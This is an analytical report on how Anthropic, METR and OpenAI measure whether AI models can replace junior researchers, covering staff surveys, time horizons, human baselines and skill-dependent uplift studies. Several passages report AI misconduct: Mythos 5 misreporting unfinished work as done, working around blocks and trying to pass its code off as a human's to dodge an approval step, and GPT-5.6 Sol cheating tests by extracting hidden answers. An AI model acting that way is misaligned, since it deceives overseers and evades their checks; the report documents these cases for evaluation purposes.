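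METR rated the selective follow-up as minor too. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone. The follow-up probably deserves more weight than METR gave it. Even without pressure, it could only lower the count, because Anthropic contacted only people who might have set the bar too low. If one of the other 11 had set it too high, for example by answering "unlikely" while picturing the best junior hired that year, the follow-up would not have caught the error.

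The sample was also small and not random, which adds to the doubt. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, five positive answers would be compatible with anything from about 11% to 59% of technical staff holding that view. Zero positive answers out of 15 would still be compatible with about a fifth of them holding it.

METR instead based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. Anthropic also privately sent METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. Without outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical. Much of that outside evidence appeared only after the release in February, so it supports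 Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not block or redact any of it, and METR wants future reviews not to be subject to a general veto.

### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote the second version of its review expecting Anthropic to correct the public Risk Report by disclosing the missing answer and describing the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR still recommended that people read its original review. The corrections would make Anthropic's account of the survey accurate, but would not address the range of answers or the framing.

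METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, reported a survey of 18 people, only two more than the previous survey. One respondent thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance of one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with any of the respondents. It published their original answers and added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had with the previous model. This fixed the problem of selective follow-up, whether or not METR's comments were the reason.

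| Model and date | Staff surveyed | Already a replacement | Likely, or a 50% chance, within three months | Other answers | Main basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, first answers | 16 | 2 | 3 | 11 unlikely | Survey |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0 | 15 unlikely, 1 with no direct answer | Survey |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 13 | Daily use of the model |
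| Mythos 5, June 2026 | No replacement survey reported | – | – | – | Daily use, with examples of failures |

Before any follow-up, 31% of respondents gave positive answers about Opus 4.6, compared with 28% about Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. With the standard scaffold, for example, its best speedup on the code-speeding task was about 399-fold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. With so few respondents, the similar percentages could easily be due to chance, or staff may have come to expect more of a junior researcher. Either way, the count is too imprecise to show how close a model is to the threshold.

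Anthropic published a more detailed survey about Mythos Preview in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect the model to be a full drop-in L4. They were almost evenly split on whether it would manage week-long ambiguous tasks, and more optimistic about week-long tasks with a clear scope. Asking about different kinds of work separately is an improvement because it shows which part of the job people think the model cannot do.

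By then the answers mattered less to the decision, because since April the threshold had concerned Anthropic's whole research staff. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace everyone, so a clear "no" in the survey would still show that the model was below the threshold, but a "yes" would not show that it had reached it. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because of its experience of using the model every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, made the judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

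It tried to do so by publishing some of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview finished some optimisation work and then ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic wrote that several full-time employees had been working on problems of this kind for months, and that better prompting or scaffolding would not generally solve them. This is a better answer to the survey's three-month question than the survey results, because it explains why three months would not be enough.

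### The verdict on Mythos 5

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did not need a new judgement about whether it could replace staff, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) found it no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 was more capable, but Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, that the model did not seem close to substituting for the company's research scientists and research engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

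Anthropic again relied mainly on daily use, but this time it looked for failures more systematically. It had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them, Mythos 5 had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it was not, and in nine it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, Mythos 5 was monitoring a software release and reported no errors because it was searching for one type while 77,000 of another type accumulated. In another, it tried to record a human as the author of its code so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it.

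Few managers would tolerate the second of these from a new hire. But Anthropic gives no matching figures for its junior staff, so the counts can't be used to compare Mythos 5 with an entry-level researcher. Anthropic found unverified guesses in fewer than 5% of the uses, and many capable people probably guess at least as often in their first few months. Anthropic also picked its examples partly for severity. In the sessions of about median value that it chose to illustrate typical use, the model mostly succeeded, with some errors.

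The phrase "especially relatively senior ones" suits a threshold that covers the whole staff, but the older question about the entry-level researcher still has no clear answer.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". This is compatible with Anthropic's verdict but doesn't settle the entry-level question either, because a new hire could not run such a project alone.

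Anthropic repeated its judgement about substitution in July, this time for Claude Opus 5. In its August Risk Report, it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary mainly for security specialists.

### Whom the respondents had in mind

People at the "Entry-level (L4)" job level differ a great deal. A respondent could picture the average new hire, the best recent one, or someone who joined six months ago and now knows the codebase and the team.

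Judging by the weaknesses they named, many staff in Anthropic's survey seem to have pictured an established colleague. The two main weaknesses were in managing a week-long task with typical ambiguity and in understanding the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. New hires are usually bad at both in their first week, and improve by asking questions, making mistakes and remembering what they learned. These weaknesses would therefore matter little if the model were compared with a person on their first day. Staff also complained about the model's taste and its difficulty revising plans, which would still count against it.

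Learning on the job is one of Mythos 5's weaknesses. The model can keep notes between sessions, but Anthropic lists cases where it repeated a mistake even though the right correction was in its notes. When Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's, it was following an instruction it had written in its notes. A respondent who expects a junior to improve every month will therefore answer "unlikely" more readily than one who considers only what a junior can do today.

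Picturing the best recent hire also makes staff more likely to answer "unlikely". Outstanding colleagues are easier to remember than average ones, so a model could match most people at this level and still look weak beside the one who comes to mind.

The question also allowed the model three months of better scaffolding and tools, but didn't specify how long the human had been in the job.

The result can depend entirely on such details. Suppose all 16 respondents agree that a model can do what an average hire does in the first month, but not what the same person does after six months. If half picture the first month and half the sixth, the survey splits eight to eight, and the staff appear to disagree about AI. All 16 would answer "yes" if Anthropic specified the first month and "no" if it specified the sixth.

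That example is invented, but the follow-up on Opus 4.6 suggests the real effect was large. Five people initially answered positively, but none did after Anthropic discussed the threshold with them. Some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, though Anthropic did not report how many had misunderstood and how many had changed their minds. There is no equivalent figure for the 11 who answered "unlikely", some of whom may have been thinking of a harder threshold than Anthropic intended.

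The fairest reading is probably an average hire after several months, because companies hire juniors for what they can do once they know the job. Anthropic could put that description in the survey and ask respondents to compare the model with their team's last few hires, using work those people did. It could also ask everyone to explain their answer, including those who chose "unlikely".

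## Whose performance sets the human baseline in AI research tests

In a test, real people attempt the same tasks as the model, and their measured performance is the human baseline, whereas respondents to a staff survey have to imagine a colleague. To claim that a model is "equal to an entry-level researcher", a tester has to recruit people, measure their speed or scores, work out where the model falls on that scale, and decide which job matches that position. Testers tend to document the measurements carefully, but they recruit whoever they can hire and rely on judgement to pick the matching job.

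### The people METR hired

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, tests AI research directly with seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, which a program scores. One problem is to write faster code for a graphics chip. Another is to predict the best settings for training a language model, using only experiments at least 50 times smaller. Sixty-one experts made eight-hour attempts. The ranking of people and AI agents reversed as the time budget grew, so a claim that a model matches experts on RE-Bench should state the time budget.

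*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the pool of contractors METR drew on for RE-Bench and for HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

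These people had experience closer to that of a mid-career research engineer than an entry-level researcher, but they had never seen the code before and did not know the team that wrote it. The baseline therefore combines roughly mid-career skill with a new hire's knowledge of the code and team, so neither "entry-level" nor "mid-career" describes it well.

The rules on AI tools also differed. Contractors could use them on RE-Bench, which may have raised the human scores. On HCAST, METR threw out attempts that used tools it disallowed.

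Payment affected the results too. METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than other contractors, so someone stuck on a hard task could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on. METR rated how long each task takes using only the 286 valid successes from roughly 460 attempts on HCAST.

Leaving out failures changes what "human level" means. When Kwa and colleagues counted the contractors' failures, as they did for models, the contractors reached a 50% success rate only on tasks of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because some people quit out of boredom or because they lacked the right expertise. That is probably right, but a developer that wanted to announce "human-level" performance could choose either figure.

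### From human hours to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. To estimate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with 97 HCAST tasks and 66 tasks that take a person seconds. They measured the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the human times on successful attempts. They counted each RE-Bench task as eight hours, and a model passed if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

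They ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is close to what Kwa and colleagues found, with models' horizons four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

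A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, and their chance of success varies from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could get a lot of use out of such a model by learning which tasks to give it, but could not assume that it had an even chance on each one.

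Human hours are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

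### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors came to each task cold, so Kwa and colleagues checked how they compared with people who knew the code. They took issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the maintainers who normally looked after it and outside contractors. Four issues had times for both:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's time as a multiple |
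|---|---|---|---|
| A missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| A change to a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, and the fix still needed changes | About 5.5 |
| Half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 14 |
| Comments to add in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, with small flaws | About 18 |

Kwa and colleagues give the range as 5 to 18 times. The lowest ratio comes from the contractor who did the worst work and would have needed more time to finish properly.

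Three AI models from 2024 also attempted tasks in the same repository. They succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. None fully completed the comment-writing task in about 30 attempts, although it took a maintainer less than five minutes. The contractors had trouble because they did not know some of the tools and methods. The models did not have this problem, but they lost track of how the parts of the codebase fitted together.

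METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. A horizon measured against contractors has to be converted before it is compared with a threshold that names an established colleague. A 12-hour horizon, divided by 18 and by 5, would be between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

That conversion is very rough because it depends on four small jobs in one repository, where learning the codebase must have taken most of the contractor's time. On a month-long project, the contractor would have to learn the codebase only once, so the gap might well shrink. It could also stay wide if the project required knowledge that takes longer than a month to learn.

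The choice of graders also matters. When different maintainers graded the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, but contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. A laboratory that hires outsiders to do the tasks and others to grade them saves its own staff a lot of time but gets noisier results.

### The latest horizons

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% time horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4-fold a year. Growth has since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months on METR's original tasks, or eightfold growth a year.

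By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Understanding AI). Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed their human times instead of measuring them.

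The choice of statistical model matters much less. METR's research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by only 10% to 15%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

RE-Bench has lost most of its usefulness for the same reason. With a 12-hour horizon and β set to 1, the curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would match the experts' average eight-hour score in about 60% of attempts, and newer models are stronger. The experts' scores are still useful for showing that an old or small model performs well below the experts, but they can hardly distinguish leading models from each other. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five other tasks, including a restricted version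 of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Cheating made the measurements less reliable. In June, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had exploited the test. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden checks. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR screens its contractors for cheating by reviewing recordings of their screens, but it is harder to decide how to score a model's success when the model cheated. Counting it as a failure could understate what the model can do, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do.

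*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America, METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Measuring those times would require many hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours for their whole collection of tasks. If five people each spent a working month (167 hours) on a single task, that would take 835 hours, a third of that total. Longer horizons will therefore depend increasingly on guesses about how long a person would take, and perhaps about which person to assume.

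For some open-ended tasks, METR had its own researchers judge the models' work instead of comparing it with the time a contractor took. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with work that METR rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results look much weaker than the time horizons. The tasks require judgement that a program cannot easily score, but METR also raised the human standard from a contractor new to the code to a specialist in the subject.

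### OpenAI's tests on its own work

OpenAI has tested its models on questions from its research engineer interviews, real changes to its own code, and problems that had held up its research. The interview questions provide a convenient human baseline, since everyone OpenAI hires has passed something similar. But interviews work because people who answer well can usually do the rest of the job, and nobody has shown that this is true of models. Code changes are closer to daily work, though somebody has already decided that a change was worth making before it becomes a test question. The problems that held up research are closest to what experienced staff do, because they stopped people who already knew the project.

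OpenAI now also measures how its agents do on work that employees give them, grouping tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It published the results on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

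The rates also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A laboratory might well give the first kind of work to a junior engineer and the second to an experienced one, so a single average does not measure how well agents do either job.

These figures are far lower than one would expect from the time horizons. In the spring, METR's best estimate was that the leading public model succeeded at 12-hour tasks half the time, while OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than a quarter of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

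The contractor comparison suggests one explanation. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows the codebase, a job estimated at three hours could take an outsider 15 hours or more, and the two sets of results would be much closer. But OpenAI's tasks are probably also messier, and its staff choose which ones to hand over. Staff may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement.

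OpenAI's figures also lack a human baseline, since they don't include how often one of the company's own engineers finishes a two-to-four-hour task without asking anyone for help. For a recent hire, that rate may be well under 100%. Gear Live (2026), discussing OpenAI's results from September, noted that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and added that interns need managing too.

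Counting only unaided work is probably too strict for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns how much an assistant helps each researcher. A human assistant who needed one correction in an afternoon would still be very helpful. Unaided work is closer to the right measure for judging whether AI can replace a researcher.

Most of these comparisons leave out cost. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that some AI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. That is around 15 times the daily salary in Anthropic's advertisement for a staff research engineer. This may be worthwhile if the agents do the work of 20 people, but a model can match an engineer's output and still fail a threshold that also requires a comparable cost.

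### Anthropic's expert hours

Anthropic has converted some test scores into hours of human work. For its two tasks that involve speeding up code, it equated a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of work and a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours.

The method takes little effort, and the speedup is hard to dispute. The estimated human hours are less certain, because they depend on which expert Anthropic had in mind and how well that person knew the hardware. They also apply only at the marked speedup. Opus 4.6's 427-fold speedup on the second task passed the 40-hour mark, but we can't tell by how many hours. There is no basis for scaling up in proportion, which would give 57 hours, because later gains usually take more effort than early ones and the hardware eventually allows no more. Likewise, Mythos Preview's average speedup of 52-fold on the first task does not make it 13 times as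 good as an engineer who reaches fourfold in a day.

A model that passes these marks can do a kind of work that would take an expert a week. But in a real job, somebody also has to notice the code is slow, decide it is worth fixing, and make sure the faster version does not cause problems elsewhere. Anthropic does all of this for the model when it sets the task.

### Why longer tasks do not measure seniority

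A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean that an agent matches a more senior researcher, because a task can be long without needing much judgement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, an agent recreates a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. This would take a person weeks, but the agent can always check its work against a target. METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

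A senior researcher's most valuable work may be a decision that takes an hour, such as abandoning a line of experiments. That decision draws on years of watching similar projects fail, and nobody may know for months whether it was right. Testers who rate difficulty by the time a person takes would class it as a short task, if they could score it at all.

METR also deliberately wrote its original tasks to need little of what experienced staff know about their own workplace. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer fixing a bug, who can guess the cause from earlier bugs, find it quickly in familiar code, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair because they know the organisation's priorities. Leaving out this knowledge makes the comparison fairer to both contractors and models, but it removes much of the difference between a new hire and someone who has worked there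 for five years.

The original tasks also leave out other parts of research. None involve working with other people or agents. In most of them, nothing changes unless the contestant changes it, and a single mistake does little harm. Few require careful use of a limited resource, though computing time is nearly always limited in AI research. Models did worse on the tasks that were closer to real research in these ways. Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving on those tasks at a similar rate to the others, so the missing conditions may only delay AI, but even those tasks were much tidier than a real project.

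Measuring learning on the job would require a much longer test. New software engineers often need weeks before they contribute much, which is one reason Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone. An eight-hour test is too short for a person to become the kind of colleague described in a staff survey. To compare a model with an entry-level researcher after six months, a developer would have to give both the same project history and let them keep working, then have senior staff grade the results without knowing who produced them.

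A cheaper option is to use decisions that people have already made. Anthropic did this when it showed its models moments from its researchers' sessions and asked the models what they would do next. If it sorted the researchers' decisions by seniority, it could check whether its models already choose better than recent hires but still worse than its strongest staff.

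## How gains from AI assistance differ between beginners and experienced workers

When a threshold is based on uplift, as OpenAI's High threshold is, the result depends on how skilled the model's users already are. A developer that measures uplift among its recent hires will report a large gain if AI mainly helps juniors, even though its strongest staff work at much the same speed as before. If AI mainly helps experts, the developer will miss most of the effect on research.

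Economists have studied who gains more from AI assistance in call centres, software companies and small businesses. The early studies mostly found that AI helps weaker workers more, while some later ones found the reverse. None of these studies took place at a frontier AI laboratory.

### Where beginners gained more

The most detailed evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 chat support agents working for a business software company. From 2020, managers gave them access in stages to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested replies they could send, edit or ignore. The assistant increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

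Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the workers by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the AI tool. With it, the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36%, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Similarly, workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the best workers.

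Managers chose who got the tool and when, so this was not a randomised trial, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The researchers also checked whether weak workers would have improved without the tool after a bad month, and found no strong sign of this.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The trials tested Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

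Only Microsoft supplied data on seniority. Its junior developers gained between 21% and 40%, depending on whether output is measured by pull requests, smaller code updates or how often they compiled their code. Senior developers gained between 7% and 16%. When developers were grouped by time at the company instead, newer staff gained 27% to 39% and longer-serving staff gained 8% to 13%. Both comparisons favored less experienced staff, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Longer-serving staff were also more likely to give up on Copilot after trying it, which would lower their measured gain even if it helped those who kept using it.

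The differences become significant if the comparison includes everyone Microsoft offered Copilot to, whether or not they used it. On that measure, juniors' pull requests rose by 13% and seniors' fell by 8%. But this measure combines how many people adopted the tool with how much it helped them, and juniors were more likely to adopt it.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a study of a single company, reports much larger gains. Among engineers who used AI heavily, output rose by 77% for juniors, 45% for mid-level engineers and 44% for seniors. But the engineers chose how much to use AI, and the output of light users fell by 8%, 12% and 15% respectively. AI is very unlikely to have caused these declines among people who barely used it, so part of the gap between heavy and light users probably has another cause, perhaps time spent on work other than coding.

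Two experiments from 2023 had already led people to expect this pattern. Noy and Zhang gave people professional writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT saved a lot of time, mostly for the less skilled, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for 18 tasks modelled on their daily work, which raised productivity by 12% to 25%, according to Cui and colleagues. The less skilled again accounted for most of the improvement, though consultants could do worse with AI on tasks beyond the model. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the tools are more than three years old.

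### Where the more skilled gained more

Running a business is much less structured than answering support chats. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses in 2023, including restaurants, poultry farms and internet shops. They gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4-based assistant that the owners could ask for advice over WhatsApp. The others got a business training guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

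On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that started above and below the median, and the effect differed between the two groups. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

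Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they acted on. The average owner received nearly two dozen. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which costs money and may not suit the business. Stronger owners picked out specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Otis and colleagues found this by exploring the conversations and survey answers afterwards, so it is less certain than the main result.

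Experienced programmers also showed larger gains in a study of public code. Daniotti and three co-authors (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to over 30 million code updates that about 160,000 developers made on GitHub between 2019 and the end of 2024. They then compared each American developer's output during periods of heavier and lighter AI use. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Americans' Python functions. For experienced developers, moving from no AI use to that level was associated with 6.2% more code updates. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though they used AI more. AI wrote 37% of the newest users' code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

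In *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) reasoned that heavier use by beginners would, other things being equal, narrow the gap between junior and senior workers. Once the team separated the gains by experience, the gap seemed more likely to widen.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A developer who starts a busy new project may write more code and use AI more, without one causing the other. The classifier's mistakes probably make the gains look smaller than they were, and counting updates does not measure their quality.

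*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of a company's top materials scientists and did little for the bottom third. In May 2025 MIT disavowed the paper, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research, so this well-known result should not count as evidence either way. It would have been unusually relevant here because the subjects were supposedly research scientists. Older articles that rely on it to show that AI favours top researchers should be discounted.

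| People studied | AI tool | What "more skilled" means | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer support workers | GPT-3 assistant, from 2020 | Top fifth on past performance | +36% problems resolved an hour (lowest fifth) | No significant change |
| Microsoft developers | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Senior job level | +21% to +40% | +7% to +16% |
| Engineers at one company, heavy users only | AI coding tools, 2025 study | Senior job level | +77% output | +44% output |
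| 640 Kenyan business owners | GPT-4 over WhatsApp, 2023 | Above-median revenue and profit | Nearly −10% | Perhaps over +15% |
| American developers on GitHub | Any AI, to end of 2024 | Longer experience | No significant change | +6.2% code updates |

### Why AI can help either group more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the support assistant worked by passing on the best workers' habits to everyone else. This would explain why the best workers gained nothing, since they already had those habits. Weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. New workers with the assistant reached 2.5 resolved problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than before they had it, while those who had used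 it for only one month were barely faster.

In AI research, a model could likewise teach a new hire how experienced people set up a training run or track down a common bug. The people who worked out those methods don't need to be taught them, but they would gain from a model that does tedious work for them or comes up with something they had not thought of. Neither depends on copying good practice.

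Part of the experts' smaller gain may also come from the way researchers measure it. If a test has a maximum score, someone who starts near the top has little room to improve. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 participants in a course on using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rated their own skills from 1 to 5 before and after. One advanced user gave the top rating both times, so that person's measured gain was zero, whatever they learned. A support worker who already resolves almost every problem quickly also has little room to improve, but a researcher who becomes faster can take on a harder problem.

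AI can also hinder experts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the tool disrupted top performers' workflow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the best workers in their study may have become distracted, or accepted an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. These workers followed more of the suggestions over time, even though they gained little or nothing from doing so.

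The explanations for why experts gain more mostly concern their ability to check AI output. Daniotti and co-authors suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. Beginners may also have less choice about when to use AI. According to *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, some teams now set deadlines that assume developers will use AI, so newcomers can end up relying on it before they know enough to judge the results.

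A beginner can gain more from AI assistance than an expert, even when the expert is better at judging the AI's answers. Suppose that a beginner working alone solves 40% of a set of problems and an expert solves 90%. Both then get an AI that answers 70% of the problems correctly. The beginner can't tell good answers from bad ones and accepts them all, so the beginner's success rate rises by 30 points to 70%. The expert recognises the wrong answers and works on those problems alone. If the expert's usual success rate applies to those problems, the expert solves 70% plus 90% of the remaining 30%, or 97% in total, a gain of seven points.

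Suppose the AI is right only 30% of the time. The beginner still accepts everything and falls from 40% to 30%, while the expert rises from 90% to 93%. The first case resembles the support centre, where most suggestions were probably sound, and the second resembles the Kenyan businesses, where much of the advice was wrong for the person receiving it. An expert who stopped checking would do worse in both cases.

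By this reasoning, beginners should gain more as models improve, if the problems stay the same. But people give better models harder problems, so the share of answers that are wrong and need to be caught may not fall much. In research, that share could stay high for a long time, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and a plausible wrong answer can waste weeks.

### Whether agents changed the pattern

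The user of an autocomplete tool accepts or rejects a few lines at a time. An agent may work for an hour from one instruction, so its user has to decide in advance what to ask for, how much to hand over and how to check the result. Experienced workers do this when they direct junior colleagues, which is a reason to expect them to gain more from agents than beginners do.

A study of the coding tool Cursor gives this some support. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after adopting Cursor's agent, according to a summary on the website Plushcap. For each additional standard deviation of experience, developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often. They were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code, as the newsletter RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with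 AI agents?* reports. However, experienced developers may accept more code without gaining more from it, because they may ask for things the agent does well or check its code less.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. It also judged whether the user had succeeded and whether there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

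Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. That is 2.4 times as many actions and over five times as many words. Most of this difference seems to come from the kinds of work that experts bring. When Anthropic controlled for the type of work, the model used and other factors, each step up the five-point scale added 9% to the number of actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output.

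In these figures, experts succeed more often with Claude, but we can't tell whether they gain more from it because there is no comparison with people working without AI. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own and experts 25%, novices would have gained 14 percentage points and experts at most eight. The expertise ratings are also slightly circular, because Claude based them partly on whether users corrected it, and users who catch errors are more likely to succeed in that session.

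More expertise does not always mean delegating more at once. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of 19 developers using Cursor in which those who delegated a whole task did worse than those who split it up. The useful skill may be judging how large a piece the agent can handle.

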